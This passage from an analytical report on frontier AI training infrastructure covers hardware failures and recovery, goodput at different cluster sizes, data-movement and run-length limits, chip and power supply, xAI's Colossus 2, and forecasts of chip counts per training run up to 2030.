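This flexibility matters mostly because machines break. An Ironwood pod has 2,304 host computers, each serving four TPUs. If each host worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently, all of them would be working at once only about 10% of the time. With optical switches, Google can replace a cube that contains a broken host with a working cube from anywhere in the pod. An Ironwood pod has 144 cubes, enough for four jobs of 2,048 chips with 16 cubes left as spares. Google can also start using each cube as soon as it is installed, whereas it couldn't use a TPU v3 pod until all 1,024 chips were in place.

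A run larger than a pod has to send data across the slower network between pods. PaLM's 6,144 chips exceeded the 4,096 in a TPU v4 pod. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several 8,960-chip pods in more than one data centre. It used data parallelism between the pods, so only gradients had to travel the long distances. Two full pods would contain 17,920 chips, but Jouppi and colleagues do not give the number of pods.

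### Failures and recovery

During 54 days of Llama 3.1's pretraining, Meta logged 419 unexpected interruptions, or one about every three hours. The most common causes were faulty GPUs (148 interruptions) and GPU memory (72), followed by software bugs (54) and network switches and cables (35). At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 30 minutes.

Developers usually protect a run against failures by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters and everything else needed to resume. After a failure, the software replaces the broken machine, loads the last checkpoint on every chip and repeats the steps since then. Frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work, but saving them can pause the GPUs and sends heavy bursts of traffic to the storage system.

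Spare chips shorten the wait for a replacement. Meta found that returning all the GPUs to its scheduling system and requesting a new set could take five minutes, and that keeping a few on standby removed much of the delay. The spares count towards installed capacity, although they do no training until they are needed as replacements.

Some faults do not stop the run. In silent data corruption, a defective chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error, and averaging gradients can spread them to every copy of the model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini. Meta attributed six of the interruptions to Llama 3.1's training to silent data corruption.

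In a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, traced the interruptions to seven machines, though some investigations took days. In one case, the only sign was that 32 parameters out of two trillion had suddenly become enormous. Meta now looks for faulty machines by running identical training on many servers and comparing the results, which should match exactly. Google built a check into Ironwood that repeats a random sample of calculations when part of the chip would otherwise be idle. This check has caught defective chips that every other test missed.

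### Training on 100,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures on 100,000 GPUs at 18 minutes, compared with the 30 that Llama 3.1's record would suggest. Meta's later job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, down from about 3.8 for Llama 3.1. With eight GPUs per server, that lower rate would mean a failure every 50 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. The failure rate per chip therefore seems to have nearly tripled from 32,000 to 100,000 GPUs. A newer cluster with a network spread over several buildings may be part of the reason, but the increase suggests that simple extrapolation from smaller runs is unsafe.

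Restarts also take longer on larger clusters. Re-establishing the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. In total, a restart took up to ten minutes, which left eight minutes of training out of every 18:

8 / 18 ≈ 44%

Even this is an overestimate, because it leaves out the work repeated after loading a checkpoint. The 32,000-GPU job spent 95–97% of its time training. If the chips ran equally fast in both cases, tripling their number would have made training only about 40% faster.

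To avoid restarting the whole run after each failure, Meta divided the GPUs into 10 to 20 groups of several thousand, each with a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the others continue with slightly less data per step. The recovering group then copies the current state of the model from a healthy group and rejoins by contributing a gradient of zero for one step. After the groups exchange gradients, they all apply the same update, so their copies match again.

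In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay per failure from ten minutes to three and raised effective training time to 80%. The researchers found no significant loss of model quality, but they tested quality on only 256 GPUs and extrapolated.

The share of a run's time that produces lasting progress is called goodput. Developers define it in slightly different ways, so small differences between these figures mean little:

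| Job | Chips | Goodput or effective training time |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, three-month job | 9,600 GPUs | 97% |
| Gemini 1.0 | TPU v4, number not given | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | several pods of 8,960 TPUs | 93% |
| Meta, full restarts | about 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% |
| Meta, full restarts | about 100,000 GPUs | 44% (calculated) |
| Meta, restarting one group | about 98,000 GPUs | 80% |

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports the ByteDance figure, and Jouppi and colleagues report both Gemini figures. Developers lost only a few percent of their time when using up to about 32,000 chips, but Meta lost a fifth at 100,000, even with a system designed for the purpose. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at a similar scale, so its effective chip count could also have been well below the number in use.

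For still larger runs there are only simulations. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose giving each group some of the other groups' data as well, so that a step can finish even if several groups fail. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, their method cut training time by 40–50% compared with simply duplicating the work. But the chips do two to three times as much computation as without the redundancy, so 600,000 GPUs would make at most as much progress as 200,000 to 300,000 that never failed.

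## What could slow the growth, and how large might runs become?

If the accelerator count keeps growing by 1.69 times a year from GPT-6 Astra's 100,000, the largest run of September 2030 will use about 800,000 chips. That is physically possible, but close to the size at which chips start spending much of their time moving data. Developers may add chips faster than the trend once training runs stop getting longer, or more slowly if chip factories and power supplies can't meet demand.

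### The data-movement limit

Chinchilla scaling, a common rule for sizing training runs, calls for about 20 tokens of data per parameter, so a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the tokens and a hundred times the arithmetic. The critical batch size grows much more slowly than the number of tokens, so the bigger model also needs more steps. If the run still has to finish in three months, each step must be shorter, and the developer has to divide it among many more chips. Eventually each chip's share is so small that moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic.

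*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates the scale at which data movement limits training. Its simulation searches through the ways of dividing a model among chips to find the smallest cluster that can train it in three months.

One bottleneck is moving data between each chip and its memory. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications at 8-bit precision in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. To stay busy, it has to multiply matrices with roughly 900 numbers on each side, and splitting a model among more chips makes the matrices smaller. The other bottleneck is the network, because traffic per chip grows as the developer divides the work more finely.

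The table gives the run size at which utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. It covers dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

| Hardware | Largest efficient three-month run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| A100 | 3 × 10^28 |
| H100 | 2 × 10^28 |
| H100, all delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10^29 |
| H100, fastest links across the whole cluster | 4 × 10^29 |
| H100, both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |

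The H100 has a lower limit than the older A100 because its arithmetic speed improved more than its memory and network did. Reaching the limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months would take about 6.5 million H100s or 2.6 million GB200 GPUs at 40% utilisation. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, one-fortieth of the limit. If training compute grows 4.2 times a year, it would reach the limit by early 2028.

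Adding chips beyond the limit still speeds up training, but by less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall with roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling the chips would speed up training by only 60–70%.

Latency, the minimum delay before a result can reach the next chip, sets a harder limit. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a short derivation. A model with N parameters trained on 20N tokens in batches of B tokens needs 20N / B steps. Each step passes forwards and backwards through L layers, with two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, and each multiplication takes at least a time t. For the run to finish in time T:

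(20N / B) × 4 × L × t ≤ T

N ≤ (T × B) / (80 × L × t)

With a delay of 9 microseconds, 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and three months of training, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes 2 × 10^31 FLOP to train. Each step would last about four milliseconds, compared with six seconds for Llama 3.1. More chips couldn't shorten the steps further, because they would all be waiting for the same sequence of operations.

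### How firm is the limit?

In the simplest version of the calculation, the largest efficient run is proportional to (B / L)^2, where B is the batch size and L is the number of layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph usually set B to 4 million tokens and L to 100. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a far smaller model than the limit would allow, with batches of 16.8 million tokens and 126 layers. Those values alone would raise the limit about elevenfold.

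The full simulation lets the batch grow with the run, and the speed of that growth matters enormously:

| Critical batch size grows with | Largest efficient run on H100s (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| compute^(1/6), the main assumption | 2 × 10^28 |
| data^0.47, from Zhang and colleagues | about 3 × 10^30 |
| compute^0.33, from DeepSeek | 3 × 10^33 |

Under Chinchilla scaling, data grows with the square root of compute, so the middle row is equivalent to compute^0.235. Later research supports tying batch size to the amount of data. *Power Lines* (2025) also found that batch size follows a power law in the amount of training data, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) found that the number of steps saved by a larger batch depends on the amount of data but hardly on model size. These results make 2 × 10^28 look too low, although no one has tested any of these laws near that scale.

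Networks have also improved. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled servers of eight GPUs, whereas Nvidia now connects 72 GPUs in a rack at full speed. Faster chips partly cancel this gain, as they did with the H100. Making models wider and shallower would also raise the limit, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much this would reduce performance.

However, the simulation assumes that chips never fail, and Meta lost a fifth of its training time to failures when using 98,000 GPUs. Communication can also slow training on much smaller clusters. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes training Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, on up to 4,096 GPUs. Communication became the main bottleneck because the software sent many small messages, each with its own fixed delay. After the engineers combined messages and made other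 changes, scaling efficiency was about 80%. Developers may therefore reach practical limits well before the theoretical one, though better software can remove some of them.

### Why runs can't keep getting longer

Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Based on 38 language models, Epoch AI finds that frontier training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense.

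Suppose a developer has a fixed release date. Starting earlier gives more time for computation, but commits the developer to older chips and training methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of g each year, the useful computation from a run of t years is proportional to:

t × g^(−t)

This is largest when t = 1 / ln g. Epoch AI estimates that training methods improve by a factor of 3 a year and computation per dollar by a factor of 1.35, so g = 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The trend reaches the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

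The later half of that interval seems more likely, because the largest documented runs are still short. Grok 3's reported GPU-hours equal 83 days on 100,000 chips. If run length grew from there by a factor of 1.4 a year, it would reach 8.6 months in mid-2028. Developers can also add new chips partway through a run, which makes the limit somewhat less strict.

Once training time stops growing, developers can accept slower compute growth or add chips faster. If the number of chips per run kept growing 1.69-fold a year and chip speed 1.41-fold, compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold. Maintaining the old rate would require the number of chips to grow about 3.0-fold a year (4.17 / 1.41), doubling every eight months instead of every 16.

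### How many chips are there to use?

A run can use only the chips its developer can get, and usually only those at one site or a few linked sites. The table converts each level to H100-equivalents. The figure for Astra assumes 100,000 GB200 GPUs.

| Level | H100-equivalents | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | at least 250,000 | 2.4 times (all frontier runs) |
| Largest site, mid-2026 | 1.1 million | 3.3 times |
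| OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | about 4 times |
| All AI chips sold by end of 2025 | about 20 million | 2.6 times |

The growth rate for runs comes from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, and the world's rate from Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The total for chips sold and the estimate for OpenAI come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

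At these rates, the largest runs use a roughly constant share of the world's chips, around 1%. If training runs stopped getting longer and developers compensated by adding hardware, the computing power used in a run would grow by 4.2 times a year. Its share of the world's stock would grow by about 1.6 times a year, or tenfold in five years. That share can't grow indefinitely, but the total supply of chips would not limit runs soon.

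Developers' own chip supplies are a tighter limit. OpenAI has quadrupled its computing power each year partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power, grow a third faster than the total, and hold about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as chip production, unless spending on AI hardware, already near $1 trillion a year, more than doubled annually.

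Growth in AI chip production has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, calls chip production "a binding constraint" and notes that new factories take years to build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes high-bandwidth memory as perhaps the tightest bottleneck in late 2025. According to Epoch AI, four chip designers used more than 90% of that year's world supply of this memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to processors. AI companies therefore can't get much more by outbidding other industries.

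Power limits how many of those chips can run in one place. In an older forecast, Epoch AI calculated that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, and that a network of American data centres might support runs of up to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. Much of that range is above the data-movement limit for H100s. Spreading a run across sites would also require enough bandwidth between them.

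Training also competes with customers for accelerators. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents had to cover research, experiments and a service with around a billion users. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power soon if current trends continue, mainly because AI agents process so much text. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that Anthropic is paying xAI $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs. At that price, a company that uses 100,000 of them for a training run forgoes about $385 million a month in rental income.

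### Colossus 2

xAI, now part of SpaceX, owns the largest operating AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* combines satellite images with SpaceX's stock-market filing, which describes the site's chips in three phases: 110,000 GB200s, 110,000 GB300s and at least 220,000 more GB300s. Epoch AI believes that all 440,000 were in place by June 2026, equal to about 1.1 million H100s and drawing 946 megawatts with their supporting equipment.

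Elon Musk's figures for the site have tended to exceed what had been built at the time. In 2025 he said it would eventually hold around 550,000 chips, according to TechRepublic's *Elon Musk Is Turning ‘Colossus’ Data Center Into a 2-Gigawatt AI Behemoth*. In January 2026 he announced that it had reached a gigawatt, but 3DTested reported that Epoch AI had found only 350 megawatts of cooling there. The site came close to a gigawatt about five months later.

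A larger expansion is under way. The headline of Gerke's *660.000 neue GPUs bis Jahresende* gives 660,000 new GPUs by the end of the year, which would bring the site to about 1.1 million if they were added to the 440,000. Epoch AI instead projects 1.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2027, or about 720,000 GPUs at the same performance per chip. Even this lower figure depends on xAI completing a third building and more cooling.

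None of these totals is the size of a single run. If xAI used all 440,000 GPUs on one model for three months at 40% utilisation, it could do about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP, seven times Grok 4's estimated compute. But Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use the site. Measured AI reports that Google has contracted for about 110,000 GPUs from October 2026, in addition to Anthropic's 325,000. The two Colossus sites together held about 670,000 GPUs in mid-2026, so these contracts would leave around 235,000 for xAI's training, experiments and customers, before any expansion. xAI may therefore have no more chips available for a single run than it had for Grok 4, even though it owns the world's largest AI site.

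### What counts as one run in reinforcement learning?

In pretraining, every chip works on the same step and has to exchange gradients with the others. In reinforcement learning, some chips generate attempts at problems, other hardware scores them, and a third group updates the model. The chips that generate attempts need a recent copy of the parameters but don't have to join every gradient exchange, so they can be an older type or be in another building or city.

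The generating chips can easily outnumber the updating chips. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it, but generation usually achieves a much smaller share of a chip's peak speed because it produces text one token at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that the updating chips run at 40% of peak and the generating chips at 4%, and that the developer trains on every token generated. The run would need (2 / 0.04) / (6 / 0.40) ≈ 3.3 generating chips for each updating chip. If 100,000 chips did the updating, the developer could truthfully describe the run as using 100,000 chips or about 430,000. xAI's statement about training Grok 4 on its 200,000-GPU cluster is ambiguous in the same way.

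Reinforcement learning could therefore raise reported chip counts quickly without much progress in linking chips together. The data-movement limit applies mainly to the chips that update the model, so a run's total chip count could exceed the limit while the run remained efficient. Developers could also switch the chips that generate outputs for training to serving customers at busy times, so the run would have no fixed chip count.

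### Forecasts for 2030

The table extends the count from 100,000 chips in September 2026 to September 2030.

| Growth per year | Basis | Chips in September 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 510,000 |
| 1.69 | Epoch AI's median | 820,000 |
| 1.91 | High end of Epoch AI's range | 1.3 million |
| 2.96 | Chips make up for constant training time | 7.7 million |

If chip speed keeps growing by a factor of 1.41 a year, the 820,000 chips in the second row could do about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP in three months, slightly more than the data-movement limit for H100s. The run in the last row would exceed that limit about twelvefold and would need far more chips than anyone has forecast for a single site.

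In April 2025, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues forecast that the leading AI supercomputer would have two million chips by 2030. Reaching that from the 200,000 chips at Colossus in early 2025 requires growth of about 1.6 times a year, or roughly 370,000 chips by June 2026. Colossus 2 had an estimated 440,000, so growth has been slightly faster than forecast. Computing power has exceeded its earlier trend more clearly. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, and it now finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, or about 1.5 million GPUs if they match today's Blackwells. Two million chips at one site by 2030 looks readily achievable, but the forecast does not imply that one model will use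 them all.

In September 2026, Jensen Huang said there were "400K GPUs coming online next", but he was also describing installed chips and named neither a site nor a run. The number fits OpenAI's site in Abilene, which Epoch AI expected to reach 1.0 million H100-equivalents in November, the equivalent of 400,000 GB200s. In May the site had about 200,000 GPUs. It was the only Stargate site in Texas that Epoch AI showed with working chips, so OpenAI probably trained Astra there on at least half of the installed GPUs. If the next run used half of 400,000, it would use about 200,000 GPUs. Using the whole site would quadruple Astra's disclosed minimum.
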